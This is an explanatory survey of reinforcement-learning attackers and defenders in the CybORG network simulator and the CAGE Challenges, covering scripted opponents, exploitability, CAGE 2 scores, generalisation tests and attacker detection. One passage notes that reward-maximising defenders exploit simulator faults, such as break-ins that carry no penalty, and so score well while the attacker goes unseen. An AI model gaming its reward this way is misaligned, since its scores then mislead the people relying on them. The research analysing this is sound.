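# Scripted and Learned Opponents in Reinforcement-Learning Cyber Environments

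## How attackers and defenders are trained in simulated networks

Autonomous cyber defence research tries to build programs that can protect a computer network by reading alerts and deciding which machines to inspect or clean, without waiting for a human analyst. Much of this research uses reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. Because a half-trained program makes many errors, researchers train it in simulators rather than on working networks. A red agent attacks by searching for machines, breaking into them and trying to disrupt something important, while a blue agent defends. Researchers may train one or both. When they train only one, they usually write the other's behaviour by hand. Such a scripted opponent may act partly at random, but it does not change with experience, whereas a learned opponent got its behaviour from training.

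### What a simulator gives an agent

*Automated Cyber Defence* (Vyas, Hannay et al., 2023) distinguishes simulated networks, which exist only as code that moves from one state to the next, from emulated ones, which run on a group of virtual machines. Emulation is closer to a real network, but it is slow. Training takes thousands and sometimes millions of rounds, each of which starts from a known state and runs to its end before everything resets. *The Path To Autonomous Cyber Defense* (Oesch, Austria et al., 2024) concludes that simulation is the most practical way to run that many rounds.

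Research in this area often uses CybORG, the Cyber Operations Research Gym, a simulator that was also used for a series of public competitions called the CAGE Challenges. *Learning Red Agent Policy from Observations for Neurosymbolic Autonomous Cyber Agents* (2026) describes a round, or episode, of the second challenge. An episode lasts a fixed number of steps, and at each step the attacker (red) and the defender (blue) each pick an action from their own list. Red begins with access to one user's machine. It scouts the network, breaks into further machines and raises its privileges on them until it reaches the operational server, where it tries to disrupt services. Red's actions come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of techniques that real intruders have used.

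The survey *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge"; McFadden, Foley and colleagues, 2026) gives a full specification of MiniCAGE, which reproduces and extends the second challenge. Its network has 13 hosts, or machines, on three subnets: one for users, one for the enterprise's servers and one for operations. The blue agent receives 78 numbers, six for each host, rather than the true state of the machines. Four of the six encode whether red has scanned or exploited the host and how much access red appears to have. The fifth records past or current scanning, and the sixth gives the number of decoys still available. About one red exploit in twenty leaves no trace in the observation that follows. Blue then chooses among 53 actions. It can do nothing, or it can choose a host and analyse it, put a decoy service on it, remove an intruder who has not yet gained full privileges, or restore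 it to a known good state.

The reward consists entirely of penalties, so zero is a perfect score. The penalty is 0.1 points per step for each compromised user machine, 1 point per step for each compromised enterprise machine or operational server, 10 points for each successful disruption of the operational server, and 1 point for each restore. A restore therefore carries the same penalty as leaving one enterprise machine in red's hands for a step, so it is worthwhile if red would otherwise have stayed for ten steps but not if red will return at once.

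Oesch and colleagues object that a CybORG defender by default observes everything the attacker does. When they instead set detection rates they considered realistic (50% for a new user account, 5% for a new session), the defenders' performance changed visibly.

Reinforcement learning turns this loop into behaviour. The agent's policy is a rule that gives each action a probability in light of the current observation; in deep reinforcement learning a neural network computes the probabilities. At the start the choices are more or less random. After every batch of steps the training algorithm adjusts the network, so that actions which led to more reward than expected become likelier and the others rarer. What the algorithm tries to maximise is the return, the sum of future rewards,

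$$G_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots$$

where the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The theory assumes a Markov decision process: the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the present state and the agent's action, and the rule that links them stays the same throughout. If the agent observes only part of the state, as in MiniCAGE, the process is partially observable, and the agent has to infer the rest from what it has observed so far.

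### Why a script becomes part of the environment

The environment usually includes everything except the defending (blue) agent. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates et al., 2026) counts the hosts, the ordinary users and the adversary as part of it. *TRIDENT* (Masukawa, Bryant et al., 2026) expresses the same idea in notation, with the probability of the next network state depending on the current state, blue's action and the red agent's code, which stays fixed.

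The step from there to a single-agent problem is short. Let $P(s' \mid s,a,b)$ be the probability that the network moves from state $s$ to state $s'$ when blue does $a$ and red does $b$, and let the script choose $b$ with probability $\sigma(b \mid s)$. Averaging over red's choices gives

$$P_\sigma(s' \mid s,a) = \sum_b \sigma(b \mid s)\, P(s' \mid s,a,b).$$

Averaging over the fixed attacker's actions removes them from both the transition probabilities and the reward, leaving an ordinary Markov decision process with one decision-maker. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) states as a proposition that the optimal policy of this process is exactly a best response to the fixed opponents, meaning a policy that scores highest against them. A different attacker would produce a different process, and training on the first gives no information about it.

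A defending (blue) agent that trains against a scripted attacker is rewarded for exploiting the script's mistakes. McDonald (2023), in *Competitive Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Operations*, expects this because there is no reason to think the script plays well. If the script never attacks a certain server first, the defender gets no experience of that attack, and its response is whatever its neural network happens to produce.

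Agents learn to depend on incidental regularities, such as the order of moves, just as readily. McFadden and colleagues trained one group of defenders in MiniCAGE with blue acting before red at every step. These defenders averaged −17.2 with that order and −72.7 when red acted first. Defenders trained with red acting first lost much less when the order was switched, going from −15.8 to −21.0.

The reduction to a single-agent problem yields a fully specified Markov decision process only if the script acts on the current state alone. Many scripts also keep some memory, such as which stage of the attack they have reached, and if the defender cannot observe that memory, the problem becomes partially observable. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play* (2020) proves that, in the worst case, an efficient method for finding best responses to opponents with memory would also solve "parity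 with noise", a learning problem for which nobody knows an efficient algorithm. The game in the proof has only two states and two actions a side. Hand-written attackers are far less contrived, but a training run against one may still fall short of the best response it aims for.

### Why researchers use scripts anyway

A scripted opponent has a strong practical advantage because it needs no training. All the computing time goes to the agent under study, which is a considerable saving when training runs for millions of rounds.

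A fixed opponent also keeps the learning problem stable. If the opponent changes between episodes, so do the transition probabilities and rewards, and *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* points out that Q-learning, a basic algorithm that keeps a running estimate of each action's value, is then no longer guaranteed to converge. Hicks and colleagues, whose guidelines came out of a workshop of 25 specialists in November 2025, advise developers to start with a "minimum viable problem" that simplifies the changing behaviour of users and attackers, and to add the realism back later. Their reason is that reinforcement learning is unreliable enough to make a full-scale problem very hard to debug.

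Laboratories that test their defenders against the same scripted attacker can also compare scores directly, whereas a ranking from matches between trained agents can depend on which agents took part. A good attacker is difficult to write. *General Autonomous Cybersecurity Defense* (2025), a study of defenders for changing network layouts, gives this difficulty as the reason for testing only against the red agents that came with the second CAGE Challenge.

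### Games, equilibrium and exploitability

Measuring how much a defender (blue) loses by training against a scripted attacker (red) requires a model in which red can choose its actions, and a Markov game is such a model. It has a set of states, a list of actions for each player, a reward for each player, and a rule that sets the probabilities of the next state based on the current state and all players' actions. *Paths to Equilibrium in Games* (2024) notes that a Markov game with one player is a Markov decision process, and a Markov game with one state is a table of payoffs. The game is zero-sum if the players' rewards always add up to zero. A simulator in which blue loses a point for restoring a machine is zero-sum only if red gains that point.

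Write $v(\beta,\rho)$ for blue's expected return when blue follows policy β and red follows policy ρ. In a zero-sum game red's return is then $-v(\beta,\rho)$, and red's best response to β is the policy that makes blue's return as small as possible:

$$b(\beta) = \arg\min_\rho v(\beta,\rho).$$

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies $(\beta^*,\rho^*)$ from which neither side gains by deviating alone:

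$$v(\beta,\rho^*) \le v(\beta^*,\rho^*) \le v(\beta^*,\rho) \quad \text{for every } \beta \text{ and } \rho.$$

Blue's return at the equilibrium, $v^*$, is the value of the game. It is also the most that blue can guarantee against an opponent who responds perfectly. The exploitability of any blue policy is its distance from that guarantee:

$$\text{expl}(\beta) = v^* - v(\beta, b(\beta)).$$

A single policy's exploitability, as defined in *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020), is zero if the policy is optimal and positive otherwise. Conventions differ for a pair of policies, which matters when comparing figures between papers. *Approximate Exploitability* averages the two players' shortfalls, while *Off-Policy Exploitability-Evaluation in Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2020) adds them, which doubles the number.

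### An invented example

The following invented game has a single decision. Red has a foothold on a server. It can escalate (try to gain full privileges) or exploit the server again in case blue has just removed it. Blue can wait or restore the server. The table gives red's points, which are blue's losses.

| | Blue waits | Blue restores |
|---|---|---|
| Red escalates | 2 | 1 |
| Red exploits again | 0 | 2 |

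A second exploit of the same machine gains red nothing if blue has waited, because red already had access. If blue has just restored the machine, the exploit gives red access again, and blue also incurs the penalty for restoring it.

Suppose a blue agent trains only against a script that always escalates. It loses 2 points if it waits and 1 if it restores, so it learns to restore. A red agent that can respond will exploit again, and the same policy then loses 2 points.

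If blue waits with probability $q$ and restores otherwise, escalating earns red $2q + (1-q) = 1+q$, and exploiting again earns it $2(1-q)$. Red will choose the larger, so blue does best to make them equal by setting $q = 1/3$, which concedes 4/3 whatever red does. By the same method, red's optimal mixture is to escalate two times in three, which secures it 4/3 whatever blue does. The value of the game is therefore 4/3 to red, and the trained agent's exploitability is $2 - 4/3 = 2/3$.

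Against the script that always escalates, however, the optimal mixture concedes 4/3, while the policy of always restoring concedes only 1. A benchmark that used this script would rank the exploitable policy above the optimal one.

A better script would not fix this, because a script does not adjust to blue's policy, however well it is written. If the script plays red's optimal mixture, blue's expected loss is 4/3 whether it waits or restores. Every blue policy then scores the same, so training does not push the agent towards the one mixture that is safe against other attackers.

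Letting red react to blue is not enough either, because the two sides can cycle through the same strategies. Against a blue agent that always restores, red learns to exploit again. When blue is retrained against that, it learns to wait. Red then learns to escalate, and blue learns to restore again. McDonald calls this a strategic cycle. Self-play trains each side against the other's current or past policies, and the choice of past opponents is meant to break the cycle. Fictitious play uses the average of all earlier policies, while double oracle grows a set of policies by repeatedly adding best responses to the equilibrium of the current set.

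### Measuring exploitability when the game is too large to solve

The best response in the invented game can be found with a few lines of algebra. This isn't possible in a simulated network, because finding an exact best response requires going through every course the game might take. Timbers and colleagues instead freeze the policy under test and train a new opponent whose only task is to beat it, which again reduces the game to a single-agent problem. The trained opponent is an approximate best response, so the damage it does is a lower bound on the damage a perfect one could do.

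The tightness of the bound has been checked in two small games, Liar's Dice and a miniature form of poker called Leduc, where neural-network challengers found between 86% and 97% of the exact figure. The bound could be much looser in a larger game such as a network simulator. A dedicated opponent that wins has demonstrated a weakness, but one that fails may just have trained badly.

Calculating exploitability also requires the value of the game, which nobody knows for a simulator. For a pair of policies, adding red's exploitability to blue's cancels the unknown value, so the sum depends only on the scores of the two dedicated opponents. In the invented game, "always restore" has exploitability 2/3 and "always escalate" has 4/3 − 1 = 1/3. The sum is 1, which equals the 2 points red wins against "always restore" minus the 1 point blue concedes against "always escalate".

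Timbers and colleagues note that, by this measure, a strong chess program with one obscure flaw is as exploitable as a program that resigns on the first move, since each loses to its best response. They therefore suggest also looking at how much training the challenger needed before it won.

### How common the fixed attacker is

The nearest thing to a count comes from McFadden and colleagues, who collected 66 papers, published between 2018 and 2025, that apply deep reinforcement learning to security problems. Two reviewers checked each paper for eleven methodological flaws. Using a fixed attacker falls under the flaw they call non-stationarity, a failure to deal with the way a security problem changes over time. They found it fully present in 23 papers (34.9%) and partly present in another 13 (19.7%). The remaining 30 either handled it or worked on a task where it did not arise. By full cases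 alone, non-stationarity is the third most common of the eleven flaws, behind missing analysis of the variation between training runs and missing evidence that training had converged. If partial cases are included, it is sixth.

None of these figures counts the fixed attacker separately. McFadden and colleagues say the behaviour of other actors is the form of the flaw that most often goes unaddressed, and their example is the fixed attacker in cyber defence. Only 7 of the 66 papers are about autonomous cyber defence, while intrusion detection and the creation of adversarial samples account for 15 each. The survey also excluded multi-agent reinforcement learning, where opponents that learn are most likely to be found. The reviewers' first ratings for this flaw agreed on 78.8% of the papers, and papers with ambiguous evidence got the milder rating, so the count is probably too low. Masukawa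 and colleagues cite the survey as identifying the fixed, non-adaptive attacker as one of the field's most prevalent evaluation pitfalls. This is a loose reading, because the survey lists the flaw under deployment and counts the fixed attacker only as part of it.

For cyber defence, the evidence comes from researchers' descriptions of their field. McDonald wrote in 2023 that research in the new simulators typically trained one side against a static opponent, and Masukawa and colleagues wrote in 2026 that evaluation still relied on such opponents "almost exclusively". Both were presenting a learning opponent of their own, which gave them a reason to stress the gap. Hicks and colleagues, who had none to present, also report that cyber environments have converged on one blue agent defending a network against one or more adversaries with fixed strategies.

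## CAGE Challenge 2: defenders trained against two scripted attackers

The second CAGE Challenge, a public competition in 2022, is the best-studied case of a blue agent trained against fixed attackers. Entrants submitted programs to defend a small simulated network, and the organisers ranked the programs by score. The challenge has since become a standard benchmark. Hammar, Dhir and Stadler (2024), in *Optimal Defender Strategies for CAGE-2 using Causal Modeling and Tree Search*, counted more than 30 methods tried on it.

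### The network, the score and the scripts

MiniCAGE copies this challenge, so the 13 machines, three subnets and penalties are the ones already described. *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (Kiely, Bowman and colleagues, 2023), co-written by three of the challenge's creators, explains that the network supports a factory and can't function properly without its operational server.

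Red has to find a machine and scan it for running services before it can break in. Blue picks one of 145 actions at each step. MiniCAGE has the same kinds of defensive action but only 53 in total, because it merges the different types of decoy (fake services that waste red's exploits) into one action per machine.

The foothold that red starts with carries no penalty, because blue has no way to remove it.

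The organisers supplied three scripted attackers. B-line starts with full knowledge of the network layout and takes the shortest route to the operational server. Meander starts with no knowledge of the layout, explores one subnet at a time, and tries to gain full privileges on every machine there before moving on. Sleep does nothing, to check that a defender can recognise a quiet network. Blue is not told which attacker it is facing.

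Every submitted defender played 1,000 episodes for each combination of the three attackers and three episode lengths (30, 50 and 100 steps). The final score was the sum of the nine averages. Nearly all entrants got a perfect zero against Sleep, so the ranking depended on their scores against B-line and Meander.

### Scores against each script

*Beyond CAGE* (Wolk, Applebaum and colleagues, 2022) lists the total scores of the organisers' baseline defenders: −3,112 for a defender that did nothing, −824 for a rule that only restored machines, and −95.5 for a neural network trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common algorithm that limits how far a single update can move the policy. The winning entry, from a team at Cardiff University, scored −54.57, and the next four scored about −57.

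The table shows average scores over 100 steps. The scores for the three submitted defenders are the midpoints of the 95% confidence intervals that Kiely and colleagues report.

| Defender | Against B-line | Against Meander |
|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | −1,134.0 | −972.4 |
| Restore rule | −184.3 | −192.6 |
| Organisers' PPO agent | −30.2 | −22.2 |
| First place (Cardiff) | −13.8 | −16.6 |
| Second place (Wolk and colleagues) | −11.4 | −19.4 |
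| Third place (Mindrake) | −12.8 | −17.7 |

Each disruption of the operational server takes 10 points off the defender's score, so red averaged at most slightly more than one per episode against each of the three leaders. Cardiff's defender did best against Meander, and Wolk and colleagues' defender did best against B-line.

To estimate how much room for improvement was left, Wolk and colleagues also trained a defender that received observations without false or missing alerts and was told which script it faced. It totalled −54.73, almost the same as the Cardiff team's ordinary entry. Against B-line it did worse than Wolk and colleagues' own second-placed defender (−14.9 against −11.5 at 100 steps). They attributed this to B-line's fixed path, which a trained defender can anticipate, making accurate alerts less valuable. The comparison is loose, since they trained the fully informed defender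 with mostly default settings and it was probably not the best possible.

### A specialist for each script

The most successful designs in the challenge trained a separate defender for each script and then a controller to choose between them. This idea came from the winners of the first CAGE Challenge, which used the same two attackers. Their paper, *Autonomous Network Defence using Reinforcement Learning* (Foley and Highnam, 2022), describes training one PPO agent against B-line only and another against Meander only, with an added "curiosity" reward for trying actions whose outcome was hard to predict. They then trained the controller against a randomly chosen script in each episode. At every step, the controller picks one of the two specialists, which then picks the action.

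They also tested the parts separately:

| Defender | Against B-line | Against Meander |
|---|---|---|
| B-line specialist | −10.80 | −61.05 |
| Meander specialist | −38.52 | −7.06 |
| Learned controller | −11.01 | −5.84 |
| Controller told which script it faces | −10.70 | −6.12 |
| Random choice at each step | −41.68 | −33.52 |

The scores come from the first challenge and are not comparable with those of the second. Each specialist lost five to six times as much against the other script as against the one it trained on, although both scripts attack the same network with the same goal. The learned controller did about as well as one given the correct answer.

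The reason this works is easy to state in the notation of the previous section. If red is script $\sigma_1$ with probability $p$ and script $\sigma_2$ otherwise, training tries to maximise

$$p\,v(\beta,\sigma_1) + (1-p)\,v(\beta,\sigma_2),$$

and for any blue policy β this sum is at most

$$p\,\max_{\beta'} v(\beta',\sigma_1) + (1-p)\,\max_{\beta'} v(\beta',\sigma_2).$$

The second expression is the score of a defender that always uses the right specialist. A defender can come close to it if the two scripts can be told apart early and a few wrong moves at the start lower the score only slightly. In Foley and Highnam's test, the gap between the learned and the fully informed controller was 0.02 points on average. Neither expression includes exploitability, which depends on the worst that any red policy could do, and this design gives no reason to expect it to be low.

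Kiely and colleagues found that such hierarchical defenders did best overall in the second challenge, ahead of ensembles (groups of separately trained networks that vote on each action) and single networks. They say the controller identifies which attacker is present, and the matching specialist then takes over. Neither they nor Foley and Highnam say which signs the controller relies on. A plausible guess is that it recognises the attacker from its first scans, since B-line leaves the user subnet sooner than Meander does.

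There is some indirect evidence that defenders without a controller also adapt to the scripted attacker they face. Kiely and colleagues compared how often the second-placed ensemble used each type of action. It concentrated on one kind of decoy, Femitter, against B-line, but spread several kinds across the network and restored machines more often against Meander.

The final evaluation used the same attackers that entrants had trained against, so the competition could not penalise any of this. Its results could not distinguish a defender with a general skill from one that had only learned to counter the two scripts.

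### What two of the leading defenders do

In *Interpreting Agent Behaviors in Reinforcement-Learning-Based Cyber-Battle Simulation Platforms*, Claypoole, Cheung and colleagues (2025) reran the first-placed defender, from Cardiff, and the third-placed defender, from the Mindrake team that included Foley and Highnam. They recorded the true state of every machine before each of the defender's moves so they could check whether an action had achieved anything. Their scores broadly, but not exactly, matched the official results.

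The two defenders appear to have different strategies. Mindrake's mostly places decoys. Cardiff's analyses machines often, and about 56% of its actions are removes, but fewer than one in a hundred of those removes had anything to remove. The state records show that only 0.26% of its actions were removes on a machine where red had the limited access that a remove can clear. This contradicts Kiely and colleagues, who thought that the defender evicted red before red could raise its privileges. They had seen only how often each type of action occurred.

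The defenders protected the network mainly by restoring machines. When red broke into an enterprise server, both defenders usually restored it within one or two steps. In the second half of many episodes, red repeatedly exploited a server and blue restored it. About two thirds of the restores were on machines where red had only limited access. A remove would have worked on those machines and saved a point, but neither defender learned this in training.

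Decoys blocked up to 94% of the exploits that would have given red full privileges immediately. Kiely and colleagues explain that decoys are efficient because blue needs one step to place one, while red in most cases needs at least two to find out that it has attacked one. Decoys are even more efficient against these particular scripts because, as Claypoole and colleagues point out, the scripts tend to repeat a failed attack on the same service, which wastes more moves than an attacker that remembered its failures would.

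The scripts also waste actions in other ways. Around 40% of red's service scans targeted machines it had already scanned, and 40–45% of its attempts to raise privileges were on machines where it already had them. This partly explains the defenders' low losses. The defenders also behaved more similarly towards the two scripts than the design with specialists might suggest. B-line concentrated on the enterprise servers, while Meander concentrated on user machines early on and on the enterprise servers in longer episodes. Red's break-ins followed much the same pattern against both defenders.

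### Changing the network, then the attacker

Wolk and colleagues wanted to know whether their six entries would perform well outside the conditions they had trained in. One entry was an ensemble of seven networks, and another, Multi-Ensemble, combined five smaller ensembles. Transfer Learning was a single network trained on a series of different attackers and episode lengths. TL + Embedding, a variant of it, also learned a compact representation of the actions. Tuned PPO was a single network trained on an even mixture of B-line and Meander. HPPO used one policy to choose the type of action and another to choose the machine to use it on, a different hierarchy from Foley and Highnam's.

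They made three new networks without retraining anything. The first swapped the names and operating systems of four user machines and changed which machines red could discover from where. The second swapped two enterprise servers in the same way but kept the attack paths. The third left the machines unchanged and added paths so that red could reach either of two enterprise servers from any of the four user machines. The table gives total scores against B-line and Meander at all three lengths.

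| Defender | Original | User machines swapped | Servers swapped | Paths added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Ensemble | −57.1 | −166.2 | −172.3 | −71.2 |
| Ensemble | −58.6 | −147.2 | −183.6 | −74.1 |
| Transfer Learning | −69.9 | −131.9 | −132.4 | −87.6 |
| TL + Embedding | −72.3 | −166.2 | −172.5 | −103.5 |
| Tuned PPO | −73.4 | −95.2 | −165.6 | −74.3 |
| HPPO | −120.2 | −176.9 | −255.6 | −117.4 |

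The ensembles led on the original computer network, but their losses roughly tripled on both swapped networks, where they finished behind Transfer Learning and Tuned PPO. They kept their lead only when the change consisted of extra paths. Voting averages out the errors of individual neural networks, but it can't correct the error if they have all learned that a given position in the observation means a given machine.

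In this simulator, each bit of the observation describes one quality of one particular machine, and a defender can learn explicit rules about each of them. Decoys also depend on the operating system, so a decoy that stopped red on one server may be useless on another after a swap. Wolk and colleagues consider the two swapped networks the least realistic, because an organisation usually knows what its own machines are. In practice, an organisation is more likely to miss some of the possible attack paths, and the damage in that case was smaller. It came entirely from B-line, which could now vary its route. Meander has to take all the user machines anyway, so extra paths made no difference to it.

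The test with a new attacker kept the network unchanged. Meander keeps a list of machines it has exploited and will not attack one of them again unless its last attempt there failed. This rule stops it from attacking machines it already controls, but also from returning to machines that blue has cleaned. Wolk and colleagues removed the rule and called the result RandomMeander.

RandomMeander is the weaker attacker against simple defenders. Over 100 steps, the defender that does nothing loses 794 points to it, compared with 972 to the other attacker, and the restore rule loses 175, compared with 193. Five of the six trained defenders nevertheless did worse against RandomMeander. Multi-Ensemble scored −26.8 against it, down from −19.5 against the other attacker, and Tuned PPO scored −37.5, down from −22.8. The exception was HPPO, which improved from −57.9 to −42.1 but still had the worst score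 of the six.

A likely reason is that a restore is worth less against RandomMeander. Meander's rule makes a cleaned machine more or less safe for the rest of the episode, so the one-point penalty for a restore brings lasting protection, whereas RandomMeander can return on the next step. Wolk and colleagues also think that the attempts to retake lost machines explain part of the result, though they compared scores and did not trace the defenders' actions. Most of the defenders lost only about seven points, and all six still did far better than the simple rules. The test is important because the best defenders' scores fell by a third against an attacker that nobody had optimised and that wastes more moves than the original. Wolk and colleagues conclude that there may be a much more effective strategy that nobody has tested.

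### Optimal against an assumed attacker

Hammar and colleagues took a different approach, with no training phase at all. They wrote down a formal model of the challenge from its source code and proved that it has an optimal defence. Their defender, called C-POMCP, searches for that defence while it plays. At each step it

1. updates a set of guesses about the hidden state of the network, and keeps those that fit the latest alerts;
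2. discards actions that cannot help, such as placing a decoy that is already running;
3. simulates many possible continuations from the remaining guesses, and takes the action that leads to the best average result.

Hammar and colleagues proved that the chosen action converges to an optimal one as the number of guesses and the search time grow without limit, provided that step 2 never discards anything useful. In their tests, the defender needed 5 to 15 seconds of search per decision to match or beat Cardiff's defender, which takes about a ten-thousandth of a second per decision but was trained for 2,000 minutes. At 100 steps, its best averages were −13.0 against B-line and −15.9 against Meander, compared with −13.7 and −17.2 for Cardiff's. They note that not all of the differences are statistically significant.

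"Optimal" has a precise meaning here. The model treats red's strategy as a random draw from a fixed probability distribution $P(\pi_A)$, and the defence is optimal if it maximises the expected return under that distribution:

$$\max_\beta \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_A \sim P}\big[v(\beta,\pi_A)\big].$$

This is the same objective as for the two-script mixture. In the experiments, the distribution $P$ was B-line alone, Meander alone, or an even draw between them. The defender's guesses about the hidden state include red's strategy, but never a strategy with probability zero under $P$. If RandomMeander turned up, C-POMCP would treat its moves as those of B-line or Meander, or none of its guesses would fit. The proof doesn't cover how much worse the defender would then do. A different distribution could include more attackers, but somebody would have to write them first. The resulting policy would be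 a best response to the new mixture, not the equilibrium policy, because the attackers in $P$ don't react to the defence.

The tree search seemed to cope with a changed network. When Hammar and colleagues randomised the layout of the user and enterprise subnets at the start of every episode, with B-line attacking, the Cardiff defender's score fell to −429 (with a standard deviation of 167), while C-POMCP scored −13.32. C-POMCP's score deserves some caution because it and its standard deviation are identical, to two decimal places, to those on the original network. The same is true of the simpler tree search used for comparison, and separate random trials are very unlikely to produce such matches. The Cardiff defender's drop is consistent with what Wolk and colleagues found with their own.

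### The opponent's habits and the simulator's faults

Some of what a defender learns in CybORG comes from the simulator rather than from red. In *CybORG++*, Emerson, Bates and colleagues (2024) published a corrected version of the simulator together with MiniCAGE, and listed the faults they thought had influenced defenders' strategies. The simulator misidentified one type of decoy as another, and blue could not remove the Femitter decoy from a machine. Some exploits didn't work on machines where they should have. Only certain exploits reliably triggered the penalty for a compromised machine, and on some machines blue's observation often left out an exploit.

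An agent that maximises reward will exploit faults like these as readily as an attacker's habits. If some break-ins carry no penalty, for example, a defender has no reason to prevent them, and its score will not show that red is present.

The second-placed ensemble relied heavily on the Femitter decoy against B-line, and it is hard to tell whether this was due to the script or the fault. The script is a possible explanation because B-line keeps to a narrow route, so blue can concentrate on one kind of trap. The fault is another because a restore is supposed to wipe a machine's decoys along with the intruder, and a decoy that can't be removed may stay in place without blue having to deploy it again. A third possible explanation is that blue had no alternative on some machines, since Emerson and colleagues' list of compatible decoys shows only Femitter for two of the three enterprise servers.

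Separating these explanations requires changing one thing at a time. Wolk and colleagues did this with RandomMeander, changing the attacker but keeping the simulator, faults included, so any performance the defenders lost came from depending on Meander's habits. The complementary test would keep the scripted attackers and run the submitted defenders in the corrected simulator. Emerson and colleagues did not do this. They compared scores in MiniCAGE and the original simulator for six pairings of attackers and defenders and found a correlation of 1.00, but those defenders followed simple hand-written rules. Such rules aren't trained to exploit faults, so the agreement can't show how much the trained defenders gained from the faults. The dependence on the order of moves that McFadden and colleagues found in MiniCAGE is also an effect of the simulator, and it would remain with any attacker.

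### Mixing and switching scripts

The simplest way to reduce overfitting to one script is to train against several. Most of the entries by Wolk and colleagues did this by drawing the attacker at random for each episode or by alternating between attackers. According to Kiely and colleagues, a network trained against one script does badly against the others, while one trained against all of them does adequately against each, but not as well as a network trained only against that script.

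Training on a mixture of scripts certainly helps against those scripts, but it is doubtful that it helps against others. Tuned PPO, trained on an even mixture of B-line and Meander, had the largest percentage loss of the six against RandomMeander (64.5%). TL + Embedding also trained on a random mixture and lost only 10.9%, but this was because it started from a lower score against Meander. Its final score of −27.0 was worse than those of the two ensembles and Transfer Learning, which ended between −24.7 and −26.8. The two scripts share a goal and a list of actions, so a mixture of them covers very little of what an attacker could do. Training against a growing collection of learned attackers, as in the fictitious play discussed later, is a more ambitious version of the same idea.

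Another remedy is to let the attacker change scripts during an episode. Samaddar, Potteiger and Koutsoukos (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Neurosymbolic Autonomous Cyber Agents*, use RedSwitch, an attacker from earlier work by the same Vanderbilt University group that starts as Meander and becomes B-line after a random number of steps. This defeats a defender that identifies its attacker only once, at the start, but is less of a challenge to a controller like Foley and Highnam's, which chooses again at every step. RedSwitch can also put the network into states that neither script would have produced alone, because B-line may take over when Meander already holds several machines. But every move it makes is one that B-line or Meander would make, so doing well against it shows that a defender can change specialists in time, not that it can handle a third strategy.

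### Detecting an unfamiliar attacker

Samaddar and colleagues wanted their defender to recognise situations it could not handle, so that it could hand over to a human expert. The defender combines learned policies with a behaviour tree, a fixed diagram of conditions and actions that determines which learned component runs at each step. To build a detector for these situations, they ran the defender against each script for 10,000 episodes of 100 steps, which took almost 27 hours per script, and recorded every transition (the observation, blue's action and the next observation). In use, the detector looks up the current transition in this record and raises an alarm if its recorded probability is at or below a threshold.

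Adjusting the threshold was of little use. At zero, where only transitions that never occurred in the record cause an alarm, 15 of 1,000 episodes against Meander and 1 of 1,000 against B-line contained a false alarm. Raising it to one in 100,000 produced alarms in all 1,000 Meander episodes and 782 of the B-line episodes. Samaddar and colleagues therefore kept it at zero.

When RedSwitch changed from Meander to B-line, the detector detected the change on the next step. If the defender only switched to its B-line policy, the alarms continued, because the network was already in a state that policy had never encountered. Samaddar and colleagues had the defender restore the affected machine before switching policies, and there were then at most two unfamiliar transitions per episode.

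They also tested an attacker unknown to the system by deleting the defender's B-line policy and the record of B-line's transitions, then letting RedSwitch change to B-line as before. The detector again raised the alarm promptly, and the number of unfamiliar transitions per episode was much higher than with a known script. This is a fair test of the mechanism, but an easy one, because B-line goes straight for the operational server while Meander works through the machines one by one. That difference is about as large as the benchmark can offer. RandomMeander would have been a harder test, since it differs from Meander by one rule yet worsens good defenders' scores by a third.

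A more basic limit is that the detector responds only to unfamiliar observations, which a new attacker may not produce. An attacker that used familiar moves in a damaging order, or exploited machines where blue's alerts often fail, could go unnoticed. Even a correct alarm shows only that something is new. Samaddar and colleagues respond to it with a restore, which carries a one-point penalty each time and works poorly against an attacker that returns immediately. In their test with the unknown attacker, they counted unfamiliar transitions but gave no score for how well blue defended the network.

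### Inferring what the attacker is doing

The same group then turned to what red is doing at each moment, which blue cannot observe directly. *Learning Red Agent Policy from Observations for Neurosymbolic Autonomous Cyber Agents* describes a method that infers red's actions from changes in blue's observations.

The first neural network takes two consecutive observations and the action blue took between them, and compresses whatever red may have done into a short code. A second network predicts the later observation from the earlier one, blue's action and the code. Because the two are trained together, the code learns to capture the information that blue's action can't explain, which is mostly red's move. A third network learns to reproduce the codes, and a fourth translates them into named actions, along with the machine and subnet each action targeted. The fourth network needs labeled examples,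 which the simulator can supply in training but a defender on a real network would not have.

The method reportedly predicts red's actions with high accuracy against both scripts and when red switches between them. If so, blue can estimate how far the intrusion has progressed even when alerts are missing. However, the network needs the observation that follows a move to identify it, so it infers red's last action and does not forecast the next one.

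The defender has one model of red for each of its own policies, because each policy was trained against a particular attacker, and the behaviour tree picks the model that goes with the policy in use. The defender must therefore have decided whether it faces B-line or Meander before it starts to infer what red is doing. The policy it infers is that of a script the designers already had, fitted to data from that script playing against that defender. The defender would give any other attacker the nearest available label.

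## CAGE Challenge 4: the same defenders against a changed script

The fourth CAGE Challenge, held in 2024, replaced the single defender of the second challenge with a team. In *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026) ran two well-known CAGE 4 defenders against a rewritten attack script, and the defenders' losses grew about sixfold. Any defender loses more against a more damaging attacker, so it is hard to tell how much of that increase reflects a weakness in these two.

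### The rules and the stock attacker

The CAGE challenges come from TTCP, a research partnership of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. CAGE 4 is set on a military base that operates drones. The base has two deployed networks, each with a restricted zone and an operational zone. A headquarters network has three zones, and a contractor network, where red starts, has one. Each of the four deployed zones has its own blue agent, and a fifth agent defends the whole headquarters. No agent defends the contractor network, so red always keeps a foothold there. Every episode lasts 500 steps and starts from a new random layout, with 1 to 6 servers and 3 to 10 user machines per zone.

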